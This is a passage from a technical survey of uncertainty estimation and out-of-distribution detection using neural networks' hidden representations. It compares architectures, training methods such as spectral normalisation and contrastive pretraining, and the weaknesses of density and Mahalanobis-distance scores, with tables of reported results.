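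Adding spectral normalisation to the CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet raised the density's AUROC on house numbers from 0.961 to 0.979 and changed the other two results by less than 0.005. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) also found that spectral normalisation made little difference in a ResNet-18. Post-hoc scores can therefore work on ordinary residual networks, which most people use.

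### Depth and width

Differences among residual designs are smaller. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* also tested ResNet-50, ResNet-110 and DenseNet-121, whose layers each receive the outputs of all earlier layers in their block. When all the networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with spectral normalisation, the density detected house numbers with AUROCs of 0.948, 0.955 and 0.962 respectively, compared with 0.979 for the Wide ResNet. When they were trained on CIFAR-100, all four AUROCs were between 0.873 and 0.887, and the Wide ResNet no longer had the highest. Increasing the ResNet from 50 to 110 layers added about 0.01 in both cases.

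A wider layer can keep more information, but its density is harder to fit. A full covariance matrix over 512 activations has 131,328 distinct entries to estimate, and one over 2,048 has about 2.1 million. The Wide ResNet's advantage on CIFAR-10 might come from its width, but it differs from the other networks in too many other ways to be sure.

### Convolution and global changes

The early layers of Postels and colleagues' ResNet18 were poor at detecting rotated house numbers because they respond to small local patterns, which reveal little about rotation. A typical convolutional filter covers 3 by 3 pixels and produces one activation at each position in the image. After $k$ such layers, each activation depends on a patch $2k+1$ pixels wide, so without downsampling it takes 16 layers to span an image of 32 by 32 pixels.

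Write $R$ for the rotation, $w$ for a filter and $*$ for convolution. Then

$$(Rx)*w=R\bigl(x*(R^{-1}w)\bigr).$$

A filter responds to a rotated image as a rotated filter would respond to the original, except that the responses move to new positions. For example, a vertical line activates a vertical-edge filter, and after a 90-degree rotation it activates a horizontal-edge filter just as strongly. House numbers contain both kinds of edge, so neither activation is unusual.

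Unlike in feature collapse, the first layer's activations still contain the information needed to detect a rotated digit. Rotating an image by 90 degrees only rearranges its pixels, and the activations still show where each edge is. The image is unusual because of how its edges are arranged, which involves thousands of activations at once. A Gaussian mixture fitted to compressed vectors apparently captures this arrangement poorly. Deeper layers combine edges into larger shapes, so a rotated digit can produce unusual values in individual activations there.

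In a fully connected layer, every unit has a separate weight for every pixel, so rotating the image changes nearly all of the layer's activations. This is consistent with the perceptron's good results on rotated digits at its first layer. However, part of the difference between the two networks may come from the images, because handwritten digits are centred on a plain background while house numbers come from cluttered photographs.

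### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, and each patch's vector can draw on all the others from the first layer on. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores on a vision transformer and on VGG-13, a convolutional network similar to VGG-16. They used four training sets of small photographs and five random seeds, and sorted the OOD datasets into near, mid and far by their distance from the training images in CLIP's representations. They then used rank tests to find the group of top scores that were statistically tied.

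| Task | Leading scores, VGG-13 | Leading scores, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding misclassified images | Based on softmax probabilities | Based on softmax probabilities |
| Near OOD | Energy, largest class score | No consistent winner |
| Mid OOD | Energy, closeness to class means, distance to decision boundaries | Reconstruction error |
| Far OOD | Closeness to class means, distance to decision boundaries, nearest neighbours | Residual outside the main directions, a likelihood score called pNML |

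Energy is based on the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated class scores. The reconstruction error measures how much of a vector lies outside the main directions of the training data. In its simplest form, it uses a matrix $P$ whose columns are those directions and the training mean $\mu$:

$$e(h)=\bigl\lVert (h-\mu)-PP^{\top}(h-\mu)\bigr\rVert.$$

If the training vectors have mean zero and vary almost entirely in their first activation, $P$ may keep only that direction. The vector (10, 0) then has an error of 0, and (0, 1) has an error of 1.

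Architecture had little effect on which scores best detected misclassified images, but a large effect on which best detected OOD images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the OOD result to neural collapse. In VGG-13, the training vectors lie close to their class means, and the classifier's weights point in nearly the same directions as those means. Their measure of the mismatch between weights and means was 0.03 to 0.13 in VGG-13 and 0.85 to 1.27 in the transformer. The transformer's representations retain more variation from its earlier training, so closeness to a class mean is a less reliable sign that an image is in-distribution.

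Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained VGG-13 from scratch but fine-tuned a pretrained transformer, so pretraining is the main confound in their comparison. Separating its effect from that of architecture would require a pretrained VGG-13 or a transformer trained from scratch.

Neural collapse also predicts the best scores in fewer settings than this explanation suggests. A predictor fitted to eight collapse measurements of VGG-13 networks produced a shortlist of scores for ResNet-18 networks. Using the shortlist's best score, rather than the strongest single score every time, reduced the gap to the best available result by 55% to 80%. But a random shortlist of the same size did about as well on fine-tuned transformers and a set of 47 ImageNet models.

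### Normalisation layers

Batch normalisation, common in convolutional networks, rescales each activation at test time using a mean and variance saved from training. This loses no information as long as no scale is zero, and a Mahalanobis distance refitted on the layer's output is the same as one fitted on its input. Layer normalisation, common in transformers, instead computes the mean and standard deviation from the vector itself. It turns both (3, 4, 5) and (6, 8, 10) into about (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so an estimator that uses only its output must treat the two vectors the same. Many language models use a variant that divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean, which also removes the vector's size.

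Removing differences in magnitude between hidden vectors can improve a distance score. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that a Mahalanobis distance on normalised vectors beat the ordinary version in 93% of comparisons with VGG-13, but in only 61% with the transformer. The transformer may have benefited less often because layer normalisation had already removed much of the variation in its vectors' magnitude.

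### Families and sizes of language models

The same method gives a fairly wide range of results across language models. Across the nine models Yin and colleagues tested, probes for high semantic entropy on trivia questions had AUROCs from 0.81 for Qwen1.5-7B to 0.91 for Phi-3.5-mini, the smallest model. Results also differed between generations of the same family, from 0.81 for Qwen1.5-7B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.85 for Llama-2-7B to 0.89 for Llama-3.1-8B.

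The shape of the layer curve varied too. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC rose steadily with depth, while in Phi-3.5-mini it levelled off earlier. Yin and colleagues call these architectural signatures, but both models are ordinary transformers with 32 layers, and the last layer was still the best in Phi. Their own results show that training alone can change the curve. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct have the same layer structure but different training. The best layer in the DeepSeek model was 28 on all three datasets, while in the Qwen model it was 22, 19 and 28.

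The kind of feature that works best seems more stable across models. Srey and colleagues tested five models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, using the same protocol. The mean hidden representation, the last token's representation and two attention-based features were competitive in all five.

Probes also improve with model size in one family, the base Llama models. Wang and colleagues report that the AUROC of probes on the last token of the first sentence rises from 0.786 at 1 billion parameters to 0.858 at 8 billion. But the 1-billion model has 16 layers of 2,048 activations and the 8-billion model has 32 layers of 4,096, so depth and width increase together. The models also get different questions wrong, which can affect the AUROC.

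### Why Llama and Mistral gave different results

Comparisons between model families can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct have almost identical architectures. Both have 32 layers with 4,096 activations each, and the clearest difference is that Llama's vocabulary has about four times as many tokens. Wang and colleagues reported last-token AUROCs of 0.725 for Llama and 0.853 for Mistral, but most of that gap arose because Llama tended to keep generating text after it had answered.

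The gap ranged from 0.018 on HotpotQA to 0.230 on SQuAD. When the probe read the end of the first sentence instead, the two models were within 0.014 of each other on all five datasets, with Llama ahead on four.

Training affects the signal even when the architecture is the same. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC 0.064 higher than the instruction-tuned version at the last token, but 0.017 lower at the end of the first sentence.

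*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports that probes on the last token of the question were less accurate for reasoning models than for their non-reasoning versions. This was true both of models trained by reinforcement learning and of models trained on example solutions. The paper concludes that such training removes information about uncertainty. Another possible explanation is that a reasoning model does more of its work after the question, where this probe can't read it.

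The kinds of errors a model makes also complicate the comparison. Suppose a probe ranks obvious errors above right answers 95% of the time and subtle errors 65% of the time. If 80% of a weak model's errors are obvious, the AUROC is $0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.65=0.89$. If only 20% of a strong model's errors are obvious, it is 0.71. The strong model's representations look much less informative, even though the probe detects each kind of error equally well in both models.

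### Mixture-of-experts and state-space models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small feedforward networks, called experts. A router assigns them probabilities $g_i$ based on the token's vector $h$, and only the few most probable ones, the set $S$, process it:

$$\text{output}=\sum_{i\in S}g_i(h)\,E_i(h).$$

If two experts are nearly tied for the last place in $S$, a tiny change in $h$ can swap them and make the output jump. This could make distances between hidden representations less reliable. The router also provides new signals, such as the entropy of its probabilities.

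*Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) tests such signals in OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 64 experts per layer, and Gemma-4-26B, which has 128. Both models use eight of these experts for each token, and Gemma adds one shared expert. The table gives average AUROCs for detecting wrong answers in five datasets.

| Signal | OLMoE | Gemma 4 |
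|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the router's probabilities | 0.565 | 0.327 |
| Similarity of the experts' outputs | 0.397 | 0.717 |
| Entropy of expert usage | 0.613 | 0.884 |
| Effective number of experts used | 0.685 | 0.784 |
| Spread of ordinary hidden representations | 0.817 | 0.722 |
| Classifier trained on all signals | 0.882 | 0.912 |

No expert signal was strong in both models, and router entropy ranked answers the wrong way round in Gemma. The trained classifier was more consistent, but extracting the signals and running it made generation take about three times as long. Some usage signals may partly measure answer length, because they accumulate over the whole answer and a longer answer has more chances to use different experts. Both models are mixtures of experts, so these results can't show whether their hidden representations are more or less informative than those of an ordinary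 transformer.

There is much less evidence on state-space models. These models, such as Mamba, carry forward a fixed-size state instead of using the vectors of all earlier tokens. If the state loses information about an earlier token, a probe that reads only later states can't recover it. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) analyses Mamba's timestep, a number computed for each token that controls how much the state changes. It proves that, when a noise term is added to the model, a larger timestep means more uncertainty about the next state. Uncertainty about the next state is different from uncertainty about the next word, and the proof doesn't establish that the timestep can predict wrong answers. Evidence is also scarce on hybrids, which combine state-space layers with attention.

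### What a controlled test would hold fixed

A controlled test would change one component at a time. To test shortcut connections, researchers could train the same convolutional network with and without them, on the same images and to the same accuracy, then fit the same estimator to layers of equal width. They should also report the softmax entropy of both networks, because a network that is worse overall could otherwise look like one with uninformative hidden representations. Training each version several times would show whether the difference between versions is larger than the variation between runs.

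Isolating the effect of architecture in language models would probably mean training small models from scratch with the same text, tokeniser and post-training. Researchers would then test them with the same questions, prompt, stopping rule and token position, choosing the layer separately for each model on validation data. To keep the mix of errors equal, they could also compute the AUROC on only the questions that both models answered correctly or both got wrong. This would leave out the questions that only one model got right, so they would still need to report the full results.

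## How the training method changes the signal

Two networks with the same architecture and accuracy can keep different amounts of information about their inputs. In the toy problem where only $x_1$ predicts the label, a network can reach the same training loss with either $x_1$ or $(x_1,x_2)$ as its hidden representation, so the loss does not favour keeping $x_2$.

Researchers have tried to make networks keep more information by changing how they are trained. Gradient penalties and spectral normalisation are meant to keep the representations of different inputs apart. Reconstruction and contrastive losses add a second task that needs more information than classification does.

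### Gradient penalties

Van Amersfoort and colleagues used a gradient penalty to train DUQ, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest centre and takes the distance to that centre as its uncertainty. DUQ computes a closeness $K_c$ between 0 and 1 for every class $c$, and training adds this term to the loss:

$$\lambda\Bigl(\bigl\lVert\nabla_x\textstyle\sum_c K_c(x)\bigr\rVert^2-1\Bigr)^2.$$

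The gradient measures how quickly the total closeness changes with the input. The penalty is zero when the gradient's squared length is 1 and grows as it moves away from 1. A one-sided version, which penalises only values above 1, isn't enough because it allows a function that gives every input the same output, and so has a gradient of zero. In a two-dimensional test, the one-sided version gave clearly worse uncertainty estimates than the two-sided one.

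The two-sided penalty doesn't guarantee that the network keeps all the information in its input either. The function $g(x_1,x_2)=x_1$ has the gradient (1, 0), whose length is 1, so it incurs no penalty even though it ignores $x_2$. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty has no effect in directions perpendicular to the gradient, and they call their explanation of why it works speculative. They also warn that the penalty can make accurate classification harder, because the network has to represent changes in the input that may be irrelevant to the class.

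This conflict makes the weight $\lambda$ hard to choose. Postels and colleagues compared several such methods in 2022 and chose each method's settings by validation loss. For DUQ, the best weight was 0, which removes the penalty.

### Spectral normalisation

Both gradient penalties and spectral normalisation aim at a two-sided bound on distances,

$$c_1\lVert x-y\rVert\le\lVert h(x)-h(y)\rVert\le c_2\lVert x-y\rVert,$$

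where $h(x)$ is the hidden representation of $x$ and $c_1$ is above zero. The lower bound prevents feature collapse, and the upper bound stops small changes in the input from having very large effects.

The spectral norm of a weight matrix $W$, $\sigma(W)$, is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Spectral normalisation multiplies the matrix by $c/\sigma(W)$ if $\sigma(W)$ exceeds a chosen ceiling $c$. On its own, this gives only the upper bound. For example, a layer that turns $(x_1,x_2)$ into $(x_1,0)$ has a spectral norm of 1 but still loses the second coordinate. The lower bound also needs shortcut connections, and it holds only if what each block adds to its input changes by less than the input does.

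Suppose a residual block adds $(3x_1,-x_2)$ to its input $(x_1,x_2)$. The output is $(4x_1,0)$, so $x_2$ is lost. The added part has a spectral norm of 3, so a ceiling of 0.5 on that norm divides it by 6. The output becomes about $(1.5x_1,0.83x_2)$, which keeps both coordinates. A ceiling of 6 is already above the norm, so the block doesn't change and $x_2$ is still lost.

Ceilings this high are common in practice. Postels and colleagues found in 2022 that ceilings of 6 or 7 gave the lowest validation loss for SNGP and DDU (the method introduced in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*), which both use spectral normalisation. These settings no longer guarantee the lower bound, so any improvement in OOD detection must have another explanation.

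A network that satisfies the bound still preserves distances between images' pixel values, which may not matter for the task. Shifting a picture of narrow stripes sideways by one stripe can change every pixel, even though the picture still shows the same stripes. Adding one short stroke changes few pixels but can turn a 1 into a 7.

### Reconstruction and contrastive pretraining

A reconstruction loss requires the hidden representation to contain enough information to rebuild the input. In their 2020 work, Postels and colleagues added a decoder, a second network that produces a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from the hidden representation, and trained both networks with

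$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\text{MSE}(x,\hat{x}),$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. A larger $\lambda$ raised the AUROC for telling clothing from digits, and for telling STL-10 photographs from house numbers. Even weights too small to reduce accuracy noticeably helped.

But the experiment gave no clear way to choose the weight $\lambda$. When the researchers rotated the digits or added noise to the house numbers, accuracy fell along almost the same curve for every weight, so it can't be used to choose between them. The AUROC for telling the altered images from the originals generally rose with the weight. The density score tended to behave like Monte Carlo dropout without a reconstruction loss, and was closer to a deep ensemble with a large weight. A large weight suits OOD detection, but it may cause more false alarms when the score is used to rank errors. Postels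 and colleagues add that reading a shallower layer can improve OOD detection by a similar amount without changing the training.

Contrastive pretraining makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. It trains the network to give the two copies similar representations and to give other images different ones. For a representation $z$ and that of its other copy $z^+$, the loss is

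$$-\log\frac{\exp(s(z,z^+)/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(s(z,z_k)/\tau)},$$

where $s$ measures similarity, $\tau$ is a scaling constant, and the sum covers the other copy and the other images in the batch. A representation that keeps only the class does badly on this task, because it can't tell two dogs apart. However, the network also learns to ignore whatever differs between the copies, so the choice of alterations affects which unusual inputs it can detect.

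The 2022 comparison by Postels and colleagues includes three methods that fit very similar Gaussian densities to the penultimate layer but train the network differently: DDU, MIR (which uses a reconstruction loss) and DCU (which uses contrastive pretraining). The table shows their OOD-detection AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Images to detect | DDU, spectral normalisation | MIR, reconstruction | DCU, contrastive | Ensemble |
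|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.663 | 0.916 | 0.992 | 0.937 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.638 | 0.840 | 0.921 | 0.758 |
| STL-10 | 0.737 | 0.752 | 0.725 | 0.875 |

Contrastive pretraining gave the best results on the first two datasets by a wide margin, but it didn't help with STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. DDU's low result on house numbers is surprising, because *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* reported AUROCs between 0.948 and 0.979 for its own networks on the same pair of datasets. Differences in architecture and training settings may therefore explain part of the gap between the methods.

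### What retraining costs

Postels and colleagues timed training on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50. Ordinary training took 1.14 milliseconds per image, compared with 1.34 for MIR, 2.26 for DDU, 2.47 for SNGP and 3.68 for DUQ. DUQ takes longest because its gradient penalty requires the training program to differentiate through the gradient itself. At test time, these four methods each needed less than 0.6 milliseconds per image, compared with 5.17 for Monte Carlo dropout with ten samples. Contrastive pretraining needs more memory because it compares each image with many others, which requires large batches.

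A larger problem is that none of these methods works on a network that has already been trained. Someone who downloads a language model usually has neither its training data nor the computing power to retrain it. Retraining also produces a network that makes different errors, so its owner would have to repeat any earlier tests. Someone willing to retrain could also use an ensemble instead. Training an ensemble of five ordinary networks takes about 5.7 milliseconds per image, only about 1.5 times as long as training DUQ, although the ensemble is slower at test time.

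### Does stronger regularisation help?

If these training changes work for the reasons given, making them stronger should improve the uncertainty estimates. In 2022, Postels and colleagues varied the strength of each change in networks trained on MNIST and used the area under the lift curve to measure how well the uncertainty estimates ranked errors on rotated digits. The lift curve tracks accuracy as a method accepts predictions in order of increasing uncertainty.

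| Method | Training change | Correlation between setting and error ranking |
|---|---|---|
| DUQ | Gradient penalty | −0.83 |
| DDU | Spectral normalisation | −0.30 |
| SNGP | Spectral normalisation | 0.58 |
| MIR | Reconstruction loss | 0.76 |

For DUQ and MIR, a larger setting means stronger regularisation, so a stronger gradient penalty in DUQ was associated with worse error ranking, and a stronger reconstruction loss in MIR with better error ranking. For DDU and SNGP, the setting is the ceiling $c$, and a smaller ceiling means stronger regularisation. Spectral normalisation had opposite effects in these two methods, but the direction in each depends on how the correlations were calculated. If they use the ceiling itself, stronger regularisation was associated with worse error ranking in SNGP and slightly better ranking in DDU. If they have already been reversed to represent strength,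 it was associated with better ranking in SNGP and slightly worse ranking in DDU.

Postels and colleagues also found no link between the strength of the distance-based methods and OOD detection. They suggest this is because distances between pixels mean little for images.

The benefit of a reconstruction loss also depends on the data. With CIFAR-10 and house numbers, a larger weight on this loss went with worse OOD detection and error ranking. Postels and colleagues attribute this to the problem generative models have with this pair of datasets, which also affected shallow layers in experiments from 2020. Keeping more information about the input can therefore make a density score worse.

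### Training for longer

The length of training also affects uncertainty. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, and fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. In all three cases, the expected calibration error was lowest early in training, then rose while accuracy improved only slightly.

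These results mostly concern output probabilities, but one test used hidden representations. For the ResNet-50, the researchers averaged the hidden vectors for each class and converted each validation image's similarity to these averages into class probabilities. The calibration error of these probabilities was lowest at epoch 60 of 200 and then rose, so the change was not confined to the final layer.

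Calibration can worsen without the hidden representations losing information. If every vector moves towards its class average, the probabilities become too extreme, but rescaling them may correct this. A falling AUROC for error ranking would be better evidence of lost information.

To preserve the early calibration, Xie and colleagues save the network from the early stage as a reference. They then penalise the final network for departing from the reference network's predictions and from the probabilities based on the reference network's class averages. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, this cut the calibration error from 3.4% to 0.5%, with accuracy unchanged at 94.6%. For Llama3-8B on ARC-Challenge, the error fell from 17.2% to 3.6%, while accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.9%. With a later version of Llama3-8B as the reference, the error was 9.7%, so using the early version accounted for much of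 the improvement. The AUROC for OOD detection in image classifiers rose by only 0.013 on average.

### Instruction tuning

A base language model has learned only to continue text. Instruction tuning trains it further to follow requests, and often to produce answers that people prefer. Wang and colleagues trained probes with the same procedure on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, so the two can be compared on each dataset. The table gives AUROCs at the layer they chose with their selection rule.

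| Dataset | Base, last token | Tuned, last token | Base, end of first sentence | Tuned, end of first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.747 | 0.671 | 0.826 | 0.858 |
| SQuAD | 0.789 | 0.638 | 0.888 | 0.890 |
| HotpotQA | 0.733 | 0.781 | 0.797 | 0.829 |
| TriviaQA | 0.814 | 0.752 | 0.880 | 0.878 |
| PsiloQA | 0.866 | 0.786 | 0.899 | 0.921 |

At the last token, the probe scores higher on the base model for four of the five datasets, by as much as 0.15 on SQuAD. At the end of the first sentence, it scores higher on the tuned model for four, but never by more than 0.032. Instruction tuning therefore doesn't seem to have removed much information about correctness from this model. It may have affected the probe mainly by changing what the model writes after it has answered. The two models also made different errors, so the comparison isn't exact.

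Training can affect output probabilities differently from hidden representations. For example, training on human feedback can make the probabilities less well calibrated. Hager and colleagues describe adaptive temperature scaling, which other researchers developed to address this problem.

### Using a probe after the weights have changed

Wang and colleagues trained new probes for each version of Llama. Using an old probe on a changed model is harder, because fine-tuning can move the hidden representations. If fine-tuning changes a vector from $h$ to $h+\Delta$, the raw score of a linear probe changes by $w^{\top}\Delta$. For example, a probe with weights (1.0, 0.8) might give an answer a raw score of 1.0, or a probability of 0.73. If fine-tuning lowers both activations by 0.5, the score falls to 0.1 and the probability to 0.52. If every answer's vector moves by the same $\Delta$, the order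 of the scores stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change but the calibration does. If the vectors move by different amounts, the AUROC can change too.

A distance score is more sensitive to fine-tuning. Suppose the training data have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on a single activation, and two inputs have values of 1 and −2. Their squared distances from the mean are 1 and 4. If fine-tuning adds 3 to both values, their squared distances from the original mean become 16 and 1, which reverses their order.

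Models make few errors on easy questions, which leaves few wrong answers for training a probe. Hager and colleagues tested a way around this. They made each model less reliable, trained a linear probe on its answers to about 1,000 easy questions, and applied the probe to the original model on harder ones. To make the models less reliable, they used either dropout in the attention layers, which adds noise without changing the weights, or unlearning, which changes the weights through training steps that increase the loss on selected easy questions.

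The next table covers probes that read the final hidden state after the answer. GPQA contains very difficult science questions, and the MMLU-Pro questions cover science, mathematics and related subjects. "Original" means a probe trained on the unaltered model's hidden states, using the same easy questions.

| Test set and model | AUROC, original | AUROC, unlearning | AUROC, dropout | ECE, original | ECE, unlearning | ECE, dropout |
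|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.685 | 0.532 | 0.624 | 0.551 | 0.306 | 0.179 |
| GPQA, Phi-4 | 0.591 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.399 | 0.294 | 0.237 |
| GPQA, Gemma-3-12B | 0.486 | 0.417 | 0.529 | 0.610 | 0.324 | 0.533 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.741 | 0.631 | 0.708 | 0.455 | 0.212 | 0.100 |
| MMLU-Pro, Phi-4 | 0.683 | 0.719 | 0.655 | 0.261 | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma-3-12B | 0.732 | 0.676 | 0.694 | 0.406 | 0.176 | 0.274 |

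Calibration improved in every row, but error ranking usually got worse. Unlearning lowered the average calibration error from 0.447 to 0.243 and the average AUROC from 0.653 to 0.593, while dropout lowered them to 0.235 and 0.631. The GPQA test has only 198 questions, so small differences there could be due to chance.

Much of the improvement in calibration may come from lower confidence overall. The altered models made more errors, so their probes learned to give lower probabilities, which suits difficult questions. But on an easy test that Phi-4 answered with 97.9% accuracy, dropout raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.181. Lower confidence doesn't explain all of the improvement, because Hager and colleagues found that dropout helped much less in later layers than in the attention layers, and that training probes on ambiguous questions was ineffective.

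Unlearning reduced the AUROC most in Llama, by 0.153 on GPQA and 0.110 on MMLU-Pro. Hager and colleagues updated all of Llama's weights but used LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, for the other two models. Larger changes to the weights may therefore reduce a probe's AUROC more, although the models differ in other ways too.

These AUROCs probably understate how much worse a probe performs when it is moved to another model. The probes trained on the altered models had more errors to learn from than the original probe did, which should have improved their ranking and offset part of the drop. The alterations were also small by design, because Hager and colleagues wanted the hidden representations to stay close to the original ones. Instruction tuning isn't designed to keep them close and could change them much more.

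## Where densities and distances fail

Density and distance scores can work without records of which answers a network got wrong, but they need an estimate of how its activations vary together. A covariance matrix for 4,096 activations has $4{,}096\times4{,}097/2=8{,}390{,}656$ distinct entries. The Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of this matrix, which doesn't exist if there are too few examples. The deviations of $n$ vectors from their mean span at most $n-1$ directions, so the estimated variance in every other direction is zero, and computing the distance would require dividing by zero.

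With more examples than activations, the estimated covariance matrix is invertible but can still be inaccurate. Suppose 4,096 activations are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. With 16,384 examples, the estimated variances along the matrix's main directions range from about 0.25 to 2.25. The squared distance then gives some directions about nine times as much weight as others, although the true variance is the same in every direction.

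The estimate also fits the vectors it was computed from too closely. In this case, the training vectors have an average squared distance of about 4,096 from the mean, while new vectors from the same source average about 5,460. A threshold set on the training vectors would flag nearly every new input, so the threshold needs to be set on held-out data.

### What the repairs discard

Lee and colleagues shared one covariance matrix among all classes, which gives far more examples for estimating each entry. A separate matrix over 1,024 activations would have 524,800 distinct entries to estimate from the roughly 1,280 training photographs in each ImageNet class, while a shared matrix can use all 1.28 million. But a shared matrix can't represent differences in spread between classes. If an activation has variance 1 in one class and 9 in another equally common one, the shared variance is 5. A photograph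 3 units from its class mean then gets a squared distance of 1.8 in either class, although it is three standard deviations away in the first and only one in the second.

Shrinkage mixes the estimated matrix $S$ with a much simpler one:

$$\Sigma_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,S+\lambda\,\bar v\,I,$$

where $\bar v$ is the average variance and $I$ is the identity matrix. Any $\lambda$ above zero makes the result invertible, and the Ledoit–Wolf method chooses $\lambda$ from the data. What shrinkage loses is information about correlations. If two activations have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) have squared distances of 1.05 and 20. With $\lambda=0.5$ these become 1.38 and 3.64. With $\lambda=1$ both are 2, the same as in ordinary distance. Shrinkage can be strong even for small matrices: in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), Ledoit–Wolf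 chose 0.79 in one test with 150 rows of data and only six features.

Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the training data vary most and drops the rest, where a small deviation is most unusual. In the opening example of two activations with variances 4 and 0.25, the point (1, 2) had a squared distance of 16.25. Keeping only the first direction reduces this to 0.25, which looks ordinary. High variance also doesn't guarantee that a direction separates classes well. *Raw-Curve Quantum Fingerprints* (2026), which uses Mahalanobis distances to tell quantum devices apart, notes that such a direction can also vary widely within one class. The scale of the activations matters too, so *Grounding Probes* divides each one by its standard deviation before applying the analysis.

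Random projection replaces the activations with a smaller number of randomly weighted sums. Choosing the weights requires no data, and with enough sums the projection roughly preserves ordinary distances. But each sum mixes activations that vary a lot with ones that hardly vary. In the same example, weights of 0.6 and 0.8 give a sum with variance 1.6. The squared distance of (1, 2) falls from 16.25 to 3.0, and the squared distance of (2, 1) falls from 5 to 2.5, so the first point no longer stands out.

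### The length of the vector

A Gaussian model also strongly constrains the length, or norm, of a hidden representation. If 1,024 activations each have variance 1 and the class mean has length 10, nearly every vector should have a length between 31 and 36. Real lengths can vary far more. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found large differences in length both between and within classes in a SwinV2 vision transformer. OOD scores were high for long vectors and low for short ones, whether or not the images were OOD.

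The Mahalanobis distance can miss short vectors because it flags vectors for being too far from a mean, not too close. In the example above, an ordinary image has a squared distance of about 1,024 from its class mean. A blank image that produced activations near zero would have a squared distance of 100, so it would look more typical than almost any real photograph. Müller and Hein suggest that this is why the distance can miss plain black or single-colour images. In a test with 17 kinds of simple synthetic image, the distance failed on 10 with SwinV2 and 14 with a CLIP model.

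Their remedy is to divide every vector by its length before estimating the means and covariance, and to do the same to each new vector. Neither model then failed on any of the 17 kinds. Across 44 ImageNet models and five sets of OOD images, the average false positive rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. The shared covariance also fitted better. In SwinV2, the ordinary images that the score wrongly rejected were spread across 728 of the 1,000 classes instead of 634.

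The rate rose in only three models: a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers trained with a particular combination of data augmentation and regularisation. In those two transformers, it rose from 25.7% to 28.3% and from 21.0% to 23.9%. The lengths in both already varied about as much as a Gaussian predicts, and normalising discards the length, which may contain useful information. Müller and Hein tested only OOD detection, so their results don't show whether normalising also improves error ranking.

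### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfectly estimated density can be bad at ranking predictions by how likely they are to be wrong. Suppose two equally common classes are normally distributed on one activation, with means of −1 and 1 and variance 1. At an activation of 0, both classes are equally likely, so any prediction is wrong half the time. At 3, predicting the second class is wrong only 0.25% of the time. The density is 0.242 at 0 and 0.027 at 3, and the squared distance to the nearest mean is 1 at 0 and 4 at 3, so both scores wrongly rank the prediction at 3 as more uncertain. The entropy of the class probabilities ranks the two correctly.

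In 2022, Postels and colleagues measured how much this matters in practice. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then altered the test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and motion blur, at five strengths. For each kind of corruption, they computed the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones across the clean and corrupted images.

They also tested networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. One test used photographs from the Cityscapes dataset with the same corruptions, and the other used scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. The CARLA training scenes were all set at midday. For the test scenes, they lowered the sun to just below the horizon and added rain. To compute the density scores, they fitted a Gaussian mixture to the vectors at individual image positions.

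The table gives the AUROCs for error ranking. DDU, MIR and DCU use the density of hidden representations, while the other methods use class probabilities.

| Method | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Cityscapes, corrupted | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
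| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| DCU | 0.794 | 0.750 | not tested | not tested |

On the simulated driving scenes, DDU did worse than guessing. MIR and DCU were better than softmax entropy by about 0.01 on CIFAR-10, but worse in every other test that included them. Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently outperforms softmax entropy, including on the driving scenes. However, their table shows the two effectively tied there, with SNGP at 0.853 and softmax entropy at 0.854.

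MIR and DCU did much better than DDU on both CIFAR datasets, as did MIR on CARLA, so DDU's results alone would exaggerate the weakness of density scores. But neither ever matched the ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout. Postels and colleagues describe the single-pass methods they tested as competitive at OOD detection, so doing well at that task didn't make them good at ranking errors.

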